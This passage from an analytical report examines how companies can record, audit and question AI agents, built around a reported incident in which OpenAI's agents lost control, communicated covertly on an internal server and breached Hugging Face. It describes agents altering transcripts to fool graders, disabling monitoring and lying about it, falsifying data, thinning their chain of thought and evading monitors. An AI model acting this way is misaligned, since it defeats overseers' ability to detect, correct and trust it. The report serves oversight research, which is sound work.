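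The state also alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80. If so, outsiders have seen only about a third of the cases that could show whether OpenAI's staff usually act on warnings in time. IBTimes UK points out that the higher figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

### The claim that new monitoring would have caught it

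OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some evidence supports this. The agents were very open in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments on some of the runs from the incident, using a separate tool that checks risky actions by its commercial coding agents. The tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI already offered it to customers, so this result is probably less affected by hindsight than a test of monitors that the company expanded after the breach.

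Still, OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it made the claim. It says hindsight helped it find more of the behavior seen in the incident when it reviewed old runs. Anthropic's replays of its own July incidents had the same weakness. OpenAI's agents may also find a different way to cooperate next time.

OpenAI also reports no false-alarm rate for the monitor. A system that paged the security team about every hacking test would have caught this one too, but the team would probably have stopped paying attention by July. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how many other runs from the same weeks would have triggered a page. OpenAI could find out by running the current monitor on all its stored transcripts from June and July, not only those it knows were part of the attack.

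More than a day's notice would have been valuable, since the agents did most of the damage in about two days. But responders already had two weeks' notice from the June 27 alert and six days' notice from the compromise they found on July 5. By July 9 or 10, when a page would have gone out, the company had already investigated these tests twice and let them continue both times.

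## Whether the principal can get a complete and readable record

OpenAI could test its new monitoring against the July attack only because it had kept a record of what the agents did. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the stored activity through the expanded system. American analysts in 1941 could not have run a similar test because they never had a full account of what the Japanese fleet did.

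Intelligence services that intercept messages have to accept whatever form the target chooses, as the Americans did with the Japanese navy's codes. A principal can choose a format that is easy to search and require its agents' software to use it. But agents may communicate through a channel the principal never thought to record.

### What a principal decides

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological record that reveals tampering and links technical events to the people who own and approve them. By that definition, the record should include human decisions as well as the agents' actions. The advice OpenAI's responders gave on June 27, that the hacking test need not stop, belonged in the same record as the scanning that had set off the alert.

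*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging each time an agent receives instructions or stored memories, takes an action, or delegates work. A reviewer can't judge an action without knowing what the agent had been told. But a record of the instructions doesn't prove that they were enforced. The paper cites a finding that 84 to 96 percent of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no control enforcing them.

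Each agent also needs its own identifier, and each action needs a timestamp from a clock the agent can't change. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the internal server that the agents turned into a message board. A log organized by credential would have shown those agents as a single user. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs in early July.

Delegation is harder to record. Ordinary tracing software gives each job an identifier and records which job started it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that these links don't establish what agents did with the permission a person gave them. Suppose an employee lets an agent tidy a customer list, the agent puts part of the work in a queue, and another agent picks it up the next day. The trace may show these as unrelated jobs, although both rely on the employee's permission.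 To connect them, the software has to attach an identifier for the original permission to every action that depends on it.

A principal can also require agents to declare their intended actions in advance. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a strict version in which working agents can't change shared data themselves and must propose each change to a supervising agent, which accepts or declines it. Every decision produces exactly one log entry, which includes the reason for any refusal, so the principal also learns about forbidden actions that agents attempted without success. A program can also compare declarations with actions without understanding the task. For example, it can flag an agent that declares 400 deletions and makes 4,000.

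Deciding how long to keep records means balancing the needs of investigators against privacy. OpenAI's agents left their first message on May 12, and the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach 69 days later, on July 20. A company that deleted everything after 60 days would have lost that first message. But transcripts may contain customers' private information, and Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared format to specify who can read the records and how long companies keep them. One option is to keep short entries for years and full transcripts for months, and to stop all deletion as soon as someone opens an investigation.

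The last decision is who can write to the store. In an append-only store, software can add entries but not change or remove them. A principal can also include in each entry a hash of the one before it, which is a short code calculated from that earlier entry's content. If anyone later edits an entry, its hash will no longer match the one recorded in the next entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' work, found that protection against tampering was the least developed feature of the systems it covered.

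Keeping the store away from the agents is difficult when agents also maintain the company's software. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair because it thought an earlier instruction not to send messages was a reason to suppress the alerts. Another removed a program's connection to the monitoring system while moving the program, then told its user that it had not. Both agents already had the access they needed because changing the code was part of their job. A principal can avoid this by requiring a person to approve any change to the recording or monitoring software.

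### One task recorded two ways

Suppose a shop has a planning agent that asks a cleaning agent to remove duplicate entries from the customer list. The cleaning agent deletes 412 entries, but 30 of them belong to different people who share a name.

In the long version of the record, the cleaning agent's transcript runs to 60 pages. Somewhere in the middle, the agent notes that some matching names have different addresses and decides to continue. At the end, it reports that it has removed the duplicates.

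The short version is a single entry. Most of the fields below come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists what software should log when one agent gives work to another. The approval and the link to the transcript follow *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, and this example adds the number of deletions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and duration | November 3, 2026, 14:02:17 UTC; 38 seconds |
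| Overall job | Customer list update 5521 |
| This task and the task that started it | Task 3, started by task 1 |
| Calling agent and receiving agent | Planner 4, Cleaner 19 |
| Task | Remove duplicate customer entries |
| Permissions | Read and delete, whole customer list |
| Approval | None |
| Outcome | Completed |
| Entries deleted, as counted by the database | 412 |
| Full transcript | Hash of the stored file |

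A reviewer would notice different failures in each version.

| Failure | Long transcript | Short entry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted 30 real customers | Visible to a reader who checks the matches | Hidden behind "completed" |
| The agent saw the problem and continued | Visible if the principal kept the reasoning | Hidden |
| The agent had permission to delete the whole list | Easy to miss unless an action used it | Visible at once |
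| Forty agents each deleted a few hundred entries | Hidden, because each transcript looks modest | Visible when software adds up the entries |
| The agent got advice from another agent through an unofficial channel | Visible to a reader who reaches that page | Hidden, because no official delegation took place |
| Part of the record is missing | Hard to notice unless the text breaks off | Visible if the two agents' entries don't match |

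It also matters who fills in each field. "Completed" may be only the cleaning agent's own claim, whereas the database counted the deletions independently. Ames's bank records were useful to investigators for the same reason.

It is sensible to keep both the short log entries and the full transcripts, because software can search millions of short entries and a reviewer can follow the links to the few transcripts that need reading. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* takes this approach, storing the full content once and linking each entry to it.

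Even a reviewer who can see every event has to reconstruct which actions and checks mattered for a particular conclusion, as Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER*. Their system builds a graph that connects an agent's claims to the evidence for them. In the example, such a graph could connect the claim about duplicates to whatever test the agent had used, and the reviewer would see that the test had compared only names. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on data analysis and coding, where an agent's work usually leaves files and test results behind. The system would probably help less with a decision that rests on judgment, such as turning down a loan.

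### The records from July

The best public test of a principal's advantage comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI owned the agents and the server they used to communicate, and was willing to share what it had.

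It had no record designed for the purpose. The server was supposed to supply agents with software packages, but the agents used it to write to one another by creating folders with messages in their names. The relevant part of its storage held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these contained the agents' communications. They made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files, because the agents split each file across hundreds or thousands of entries.

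METR thinks that over 90 percent of the other 18.8 million entries had to do with agents cheating on hacking tasks, and that less than 5 percent came from the server's normal work. The investigators could separate out the messages because the agents began them with the same two letters, a convention that OpenAI had no part in choosing.

The messages were also hard to read. Many were strings of capital letters, abbreviations and agents' invented names, and the investigators often needed a lot of context to understand them. Reid and colleagues warn that communication in systems with many agents can drift beyond what people can read. On the message board, OpenAI was in much the same position as an intelligence service that has intercepted another party's messages.

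OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' chains of thought, which gave the investigators a large advantage over an intelligence service. American codebreakers could sometimes read a Japanese diplomat's messages, but they had no record of what he was thinking when he sent them. The investigators took 100 of the agents' messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the moment each was written. They found the exact action for 93 messages and identified the likely sender of another six. The investigators could then read an agent's reasoning just before it sent a message, and the reactions of the agents that received it.

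#### Missing times and missing activity

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing available. The investigators therefore estimated them by finding moments when an agent saw the time, such as when it asked its computer for the date, and assuming that the steps in between took equally long. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that the investigators could check their estimates.

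Estimating the times worked well in most cases, but it left some doubt about which agent did what first. METR found agents that seemed to have made a discovery before the agent that publicized it, and acknowledges that the estimated times may be wrong. Recording the time of each action would have avoided this problem and taken only a few bytes per action.

METR estimates that the transcripts cover a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. In a sample of 100 messages, 93 were found in the transcripts, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent. Some activity disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts seem to end early. Agents also exchanged messages in other places, including outside services, though METR believes those accounted for a small minority of the messages.

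The missing 10 percent may not be random. METR saw weak evidence that the agents caused some of the resets by trying to interfere with their environment. If so, the missing parts are more likely than the rest to contain serious misconduct.

Earlier versions of the data were much less complete. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered the shortfall because they could check the transcripts against a separate record of the messages. OpenAI then ran a simpler search, for any transcript that mentioned the message board, and found nearly all the agents involved. If every entry had included a field for the services an agent used, OpenAI could have selected those transcripts at the start.

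#### Altered transcripts

METR estimates that agents had made small alterations to over 7 percent of the transcripts. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI claims that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or different attempts, but neither organization explains the discrepancy, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

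METR found no agent that had successfully changed its transcript after the fact. Many agents edited or deleted log files on their own machines, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which a separate system had collected. This is good evidence for keeping records where agents can't reach them. The message board was less secure. Agents had gained administrator access to its server by July 19, and OpenAI copied the contents on July 20, so METR can't rule out that the agents deleted or changed some messages.

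A chain of hashes would have helped protect the message board, but it would not have prevented the alterations METR found in the transcripts, because those agents caused false information to be recorded in the first place. An independent record, such as the customer database's own count of deletions, is a better defense against that.

An outside investigator depends on the principal for access. METR's team could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of data. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough independent investigation needs complete transcripts or environments and the ability to run the models involved. Keeping the environments matters because a transcript alone may not be enough to re-run an incident.

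### The cost of storing and reading records

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging everything becomes impractical. In their example, a bank whose agents sign up new clients would face high costs for storing and processing the data if it recorded every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents. They recommend recording less, and monitoring a loan decision more closely than a meeting summary.

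Storage is probably the smaller part of the problem. The METR transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). If a typical one had 5 million tokens at about four characters each, all 1,300 would take up around 26 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. By contrast, METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in its six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. Some of that went on the message board, and few investigations would need as much analysis, but the difference still supports Simon's argument that readers bear most of the cost of information. Storage costs rise if a principal also keeps copies of each agent's environment, which can be far larger than the text.

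Simple logging doesn't slow an agent down much either, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The paper attributes most of the delay to scanning content or asking a model to check it. One scan before each action added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. So a principal can record even actions it has no plan to review.

Srikumar and Nguyen also point to sampling, in which security teams log, for example, one in every 1,000 packets of network traffic. Sampling works well for measuring ordinary traffic but poorly for finding rare problems. The worked example has ten serious records a day, so an organization that kept one record in 1,000 at random would store a serious one about once every 100 days. It would do better to keep a short entry for every action and save money on storing the full text of low-risk work. A million entries a day, at 1,000 characters each, would take up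 about one gigabyte.

This compromise can lose important information. In the customer-list example, the short entry left out the agent's decision to go on deleting, and an organization that had discarded the transcript could never recover it. A task that looks harmless may also turn out to matter later. OpenAI's agents left their first message during a training task that needed a missing data file, not during a hacking test.

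### Records held by other companies

Even a bank willing to pay for complete records would not have them all in one place. Srikumar and Nguyen note that different companies hold different parts and don't share them. The records of the July attack were also split among companies. Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and a third company hosted an account where the agents had stored files. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings, they found that Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the same account and the name of OpenAI's server.

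A principal also depends on its vendors to keep their parts of the record working. OpenAI (2026) told customers that it had left out a setting when it reorganized the software behind its developer service in November 2025. The service then stopped recording some administrative events, such as the creation of access keys and the removal of users. A separate fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and nothing alerted the company to the fall in the number of entries. OpenAI learned of the gap on February 19, 2026, from a customer's complaint.

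OpenAI fixed the fault that evening and began rebuilding the missing entries from other data. But it hadn't stored the details of who carried out each action anywhere else, so they are permanently lost. Investigators looking for a mole would consider those details the most important part of each entry. A customer investigating an access key from that period might learn that someone created it but not who.

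The usual proposal for making records complete and readable is a shared format. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to agree on what an agent's trace should contain, including which model and tools it used and what data it accessed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* adds that the record should still be useful when parts are missing, because no single organization controls a model from training to everyday use. Agreeing on a format will take time, though, and having one would not have prevented the gap at OpenAI.

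In the meantime, a principal can keep its own copy of everything its agents send to a vendor and receive back. The copy won't show what happens inside the vendor's systems, but it gives the principal evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor. The principal can also run a simple check for sudden drops in log entries. If agents normally produce 40,000 entries an hour and suddenly produce 400, someone should find out whether the agents slowed down or the recorder failed. OpenAI added a check of this kind after the February incident.

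### When agents expect a record to be graded

A record becomes less reliable if agents learn that their scores depend on it. The agents in the July tests believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. METR found that at least 20 percent of them clearly expressed interest in altering their transcripts, and estimates with looser criteria came to about 50 percent. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so merely expecting one was enough to prompt this interest.

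The agents left their chains of thought alone, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR isn't sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have had little reason to worry about what was in them. They may also have relied on a published description of the test. The agents tried to falsify the part of the record they expected to affect their scores, but their chains of thought gave investigators the clearest evidence of what they were trying to do.

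This is one incident involving mostly one model, but it suggests that a principal should not score agents on the record it uses to oversee them. Training can distort short entries too. If an agent has to state its purpose before acting, and vague statements get approved faster than accurate ones, training on the results will produce vague statements. The agent has less influence over fields that other software fills in, such as times, permissions and counts.

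One objection to scoring runs without the agent's reasoning is that the principal gives up useful information. One of OpenAI's agents earned a reward in training by copying a hidden answer, which made similar behavior more likely. A grader that read the agent's reasoning might have denied it the reward. But a principal can use what it finds in the reasoning to fix the faulty task, then score later runs without using the reasoning. This is slower, and some cheating will earn rewards before anyone notices. It probably also puts some pressure on the reasoning to look clean, since a company will prefer models whose records do, but much less than scoring the reasoning in every run would.

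## Whether an agent's answers count as evidence

A principal that finds a gap in its records can ask the agent what happened. In the customer-list example, an investigator could ask the cleaning agent whether it compared addresses before deleting 412 entries, and get a fluent answer within seconds. But if the agent would say yes whether or not it had compared them, a yes is no evidence that it did.

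The METR and Redwood Research team that investigated the Hugging Face attack could not question the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI told the team that its own researchers could not question it either. A principal that wants to question its agents later has to keep the model available as well as the transcripts.

There are four main ways to get an agent's account of what it did.

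| Way of questioning | What it could reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent afterwards why it acted | A motive, or a step missing from the record | The agent may make up a plausible reason or repeat an earlier falsehood |
| Read its chain of thought | Plans and doubts from before the action | The text may leave out what drove the decision |
| Ask another copy of the same model | How the model tends to behave, or what an obscure passage means | The copy did not do the work and may share the original's mistakes |
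| Train the agent to report its own faults | Misconduct that nobody suspected | The agent may overlook faults, conceal them or confess to things it did not do |

### What a polygraph result is worth

Intelligence services have long questioned their own staff, and American agencies often use a polygraph, which records physical reactions such as pulse and sweating as the person answers. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, with the test set either to catch most spies or to limit false alarms.

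| Setting | Result | Spies | Other employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Catch most spies | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Limit false alarms | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Limit false alarms | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

At the first setting, only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. At the second, about one in 20 is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

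Base rates explain the false alarms, but the table can also be used to work out how much a single result should change an investigator's mind. The calculation is easiest with odds, the number of guilty people for each innocent one:

**odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of the answer if guilty ÷ chance of the answer if innocent)**

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. At the first setting, 80 percent of spies fail and 16 percent of other employees do, so a failure multiplies the odds by 5. At the second, a failure multiplies them by about 51. But a pass at the second setting lowers the odds only slightly, multiplying them by 0.8, because nearly everyone passes, including most spies. Aldrich Ames passed while he was spying. If the ratio is exactly 1, the answer doesn't change the odds.

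The same reasoning applies to agents. An admission can be strong evidence even from a kind of agent that usually lies, provided that innocent agents hardly ever confess. Suppose that 95 percent of agents that misbehaved deny it when asked and 5 percent admit it, while one innocent agent in 10,000 also confesses. A denial then multiplies the odds of misconduct by 0.95, which barely changes them, but an admission multiplies them by 500. In the worked example, about 0.1 percent of the records that the single filter flagged contained a serious problem, and an admission would raise the probability for one of those records to about one in three.

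### Asking the agent afterwards

An employee questioned about last month's work may remember things he never wrote down, but an agent usually has only its transcript and any notes it stored. If the principal has not kept the original reasoning, the agent must infer a likely motive from its own actions, much as an outsider would. It can therefore give a false explanation without intending to deceive.

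An agent may also repeat a claim that the record contradicts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable broadly released model, describes a test by Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI systems. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified the data labels. Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. This shows that direct questioning can fail to get the truth from an agent, but OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened, so we can't tell from this test how reliable such questioning is.

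The obvious remedy is to compare the answer with the record. In a large AI-run organization, another model would probably have to do this, and models seem to be better at recognizing false reports than true ones. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether three language models could tell from a verified record if a report was honest. They were right in 93 to 100 percent of cases when the report was a lie, but in only 84, 74 and 62 percent when nothing had gone wrong and the record agreed with the report.

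Of the three checkers, the one that cleared the smallest share of honest reports caught every lie, so it would look excellent in a test that used only lies. If it checked 1,000 answers, 10 of them false, it would catch all 10 but fail to clear about 380 of the 990 honest ones. Polygraphs have the same problem, so a principal should include honest answers when testing such a checker.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

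A chain of thought has an advantage over a later explanation because the model writes it before acting. But researchers have found that the chain of thought often omits what changed the model's answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favored the answer, another that the model had chosen it before, and a third that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the experiment's 41,832 runs.

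The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best, and bigger models were not reliably better. It also varied with the type of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert favored the answer | 53.9% |
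| Data attached to the question listed the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected the answer | 77.7% |
| The answer came from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% |

This is fairly encouraging for someone looking for misconduct, because the models' answers were most likely to disclose hints that involved breaking rules. They were least likely to disclose ordinary influences, such as deference to an expert, and those omissions may matter when a principal wants to know why an agent turned down a loan.

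The percentages depend heavily on how the researcher defines an acknowledgment. The figures above come from an AI judge that decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method counted any text containing certain keywords as an acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of AI judges. It gave 82.6 percent overall, and 97.3 percent instead of 53.9 for the expert's opinion. A keyword search would count a response that mentions the professor but presents the answer as worked out independently, even though the response doesn't acknowledge that the professor's opinion changed the answer.

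*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. A hint might prompt a model to consider an argument that it then actually follows, so the text would describe the steps correctly and leave out only what prompted them. The paper's experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the systems companies use as agents. Even if they do, a principal often needs to know what prompted the steps. If an agent changed a supplier's bank details because a stranger emailed it, the principal needs to know about the email, even if the agent gave a sound argument for the change.

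Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers to users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. One model mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. A principal that keeps only an agent's final answer therefore loses much of what the agent disclosed in its reasoning.

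#### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

How much the reasoning reveals can also vary from one model to the next. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. To measure this, OpenAI gave a second model Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, asked that model a question about what Astra had done, and compared the answers with the known facts.

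Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence that the monitor needed. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote at length. Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

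Length did not explain the difference in two of the tests. One examined whether a patient's stated opinion influenced the model's answer to a health question. The opinion did shift Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so here the answer was a better guide than the reasoning had become. This is the reverse of the pattern Young found, and it is a good reason to keep both the answers and the reasoning.

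Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on competition mathematics with no chain of thought. AISI estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is roughly right, a blank chain of thought is weaker evidence than it used to be that the agent did nothing complicated.

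Astra also has more control than Sol over how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI instructed models to write their reasoning in particular ways, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

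When OpenAI told Astra to avoid its monitors in tests, the model sometimes succeeded, though the company found no sign that it could hide the long reasoning that difficult tasks require. OpenAI also says that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra may therefore cause fewer incidents than Sol, but each one may be harder to explain from the model's reasoning. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

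Most principals see less of a model's reasoning than OpenAI does, because they buy access to the model and receive only a summary. AISI found that up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing when Astra worked on long simulated security tasks. A company in that position should probably base its oversight on the agent's actions and treat any reasoning it receives as a supplement.

### Agents that report themselves, and agents that report others

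A principal could train its agents to disclose their own misconduct without waiting for an investigator to ask. OpenAI lists such confessions, along with monitoring a model's internal activity, among the methods that might supplement or replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

Early experiments are promising. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models on examples in which they made a factual error and then admitted it. Afterwards, the models were more likely to confess to a hidden harmful objective when questioned about a sabotage task, even under pressure to conceal it. The honesty extended to sabotage even though the training covered only small, innocent mistakes. But this result is of limited use if overseers don't know which agent to question.

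OpenAI tried a related approach on GPT-4.1, an older model, by training it to disclose its own misbehavior without trying to change what it did. This reduced the number of successful attacks that went undetected. Training the model to ignore malicious instructions also reduced that number, but one version of that training made it ignore harmless instructions too, and its compliance with ordinary system instructions fell from 97 to 4 percent. Training for disclosure avoided this side effect and needed fewer examples. It is a sensible fallback for a principal that can't remove a fault without damaging the agent, though the result may not hold for newer models.

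False confessions could overwhelm the reviewers in such a system. If agents in the worked example confessed to half of the day's 10 serious problems and falsely confessed in one in 1,000 of its million or so harmless records, the five reviewers would receive about 1,005 confessions, of which five were real. They can check only 240 cases a day. At one false confession in 10,000, they would receive about 105 and could check them all. Training that rewards every confession could easily raise the false rate, while training that penalizes the admitted misconduct would teach agents not to confess. A principal would need to reward accuracy, which it can judge only for the cases it has checked.

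Without such training, agents seem to volunteer very little information. METR's investigators had AI agents search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the July attack for agents that considered telling a person what the others were doing. The search found three to six, less than half a percent, and none of them tried to tell anyone. Yet many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious.

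The agents gave ordinary reasons for not reporting. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. A few treated the agents' own message board as the proper authority. One of them saw a private key exposed in a log and posted an urgent request for containment on the board.

Employees are only slightly better than these agents at reporting problems. Ames and Hanssen were each reported by a colleague, but those colleagues had a supervisor or security office to tell, whereas the July agents were given a test with no user present. A principal could give its agents a way to report problems and instruct them to use it. Nobody tried this in July, so the transcripts can't show whether it would have worked. They do show that a lack of reports, even from more than a thousand agents, isn't evidence that nothing is wrong.

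### When many copies agree

A principal that doubts an agent's answer can easily ask as many copies of the model as it likes about the same event, much as an investigator who doubts one witness usually looks for another. But the copies may agree only because they are all wrong in the same way.

Intelligence services made this mistake before the Iraq war of 2003. The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), by the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction, examined the claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. Virtually all the information came from one Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports based on them. American officials had almost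 no direct access to him. An analyst with a thick file of consistent reports could feel well informed, but the reports were consistent because they came from the same man.

The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that another apparent source was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and other officials kept using it. The best independent evidence counted against Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said the mobile factories took, but analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to deceive them.

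Something similar happened on the agents' message board in July. The agents falsely believed that a scorer read transcripts, and they passed this on to newcomers as an established fact. METR traces the belief to a published paper about the test. An investigator who asked 50 of those agents how the scoring worked might have heard the same answer 50 times, all based on a misreading of that one paper. The agent that set up the main board also misjudged how independent the others were. When they began posting, it apparently thought that many agents had independently discovered this way of communicating at the same time, and did not realize how far it had inspired them.

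Agreement among copies of an agent is weaker evidence when the copies share errors. Suppose an investigator asks three copies whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule. Each says yes 80 percent of the time if the agent knew and 20 percent of the time if it didn't, so one yes multiplies the odds that it knew by 4. If the copies erred independently, three yeses would multiply the odds by 64. Now suppose that half the time something they share, such as a misleading line in the transcript, makes them all give the same answer, which is no more reliable than one copy's. Then three yeses multiply the odds by only 6.3.

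Asking more copies slightly weakens the evidence. Ten unanimous copies would multiply the odds by about 4.5, less than three would. Ten independent witnesses who are each right 80 percent of the time would all be right only about 11 percent of the time, so perfect agreement among ten copies is probably a single judgment repeated.

Copies can still help if they have seen different things. When the July agents' computing environments began resetting, some agents blamed a shortage of memory. Others had been through resets with no such shortage, and the board dropped the theory. Although these agents were mostly copies of one model, each had its own observations. Ten copies that read the same transcript add no observations beyond those of a single copy. Re-running the model from the same point is a better way to learn how it tends to act than asking copies for their opinion.

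Using a model to interpret the conduct of its own copies carries a further risk. METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had. Using a model from a different company would reduce this risk, although companies train their models on much of the same text.

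### Using an answer as a lead

An agent's answer is most useful when the investigator can check it against a record the agent did not write. If the cleaning agent says it compared addresses before deleting the duplicates, the database log should show that it read the address field. If it says the planning agent approved the deletions, there should be a message from the planning agent. The investigator doesn't have to trust the answer, because it only narrows down where to look, which can save a lot of time when the transcript runs to 60 pages. A false answer is also informative, since an agent that lies about its checks is a more serious problem than one that skipped them.

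It helps to question an agent before showing it the evidence. An agent that has read the log can fit its story to it, but if it correctly describes an event it could not have looked up, its answer is evidence. Similarly, polygraph examiners get some of their most useful results when a nervous employee admits to something specific that investigators can confirm, even though the test's verdict may be unreliable.

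An agent's answer provides no evidence when guilty and innocent agents would give the same one and no outside record can confirm or contradict it. Most denials and most statements about motive are like this. If the cleaning agent says it meant well, no log can show whether it did. If nine more copies read its transcript and agree, they add almost no evidence.

When the value of agents' answers as evidence lies between these extremes, a principal can measure it by questioning agents whose conduct it already knows. Suppose it questions 100 agents that misbehaved and 100 that did not, and 40 of the first group and 2 of the second admit to misconduct. An admission is then 20 times as likely from an agent that misbehaved, so it multiplies the odds of misconduct by 20. In the worked example, 8.8 percent of the records that passed through both filters involved a real problem. For one of those records,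 an admission would raise the probability of a real problem to about 66 percent.

That estimate would have the same weakness as any seeded test, because agents may answer differently when they suspect an exercise. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples across the two reported effort settings. But even if we take the estimate's figures at face value, a denial would lower the probability only from 8.8 percent to about 5.6 percent, so a reviewer would be wrong to close the case on the agent's word.

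## Whether AI filters relieve the reviewers or move the shortage

A reviewer who can't close a case based only on an agent's account has to check the record. People can read almost none of that record after an incident as large as the July attack on Hugging Face.

The METR and Redwood Research investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. If these averaged 3 million tokens, a lower figure than the one used earlier to estimate storage, they would total roughly 2.9 billion words, at about three-quarters of a word per token. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 195,000 hours, or some 98 working years, to read them all. If the three investigators had read at that speed for eight hours a day during their six days at OpenAI, they would have finished about one transcript between them.

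An AI model reads far faster than a person. OpenAI let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute at first and 400 million by their last visit. At the higher limit, a model could in principle read all the transcripts in about ten minutes. So AI filters can relieve a shortage of readers, but they also create new work for people.

### How the investigators used AI analysts

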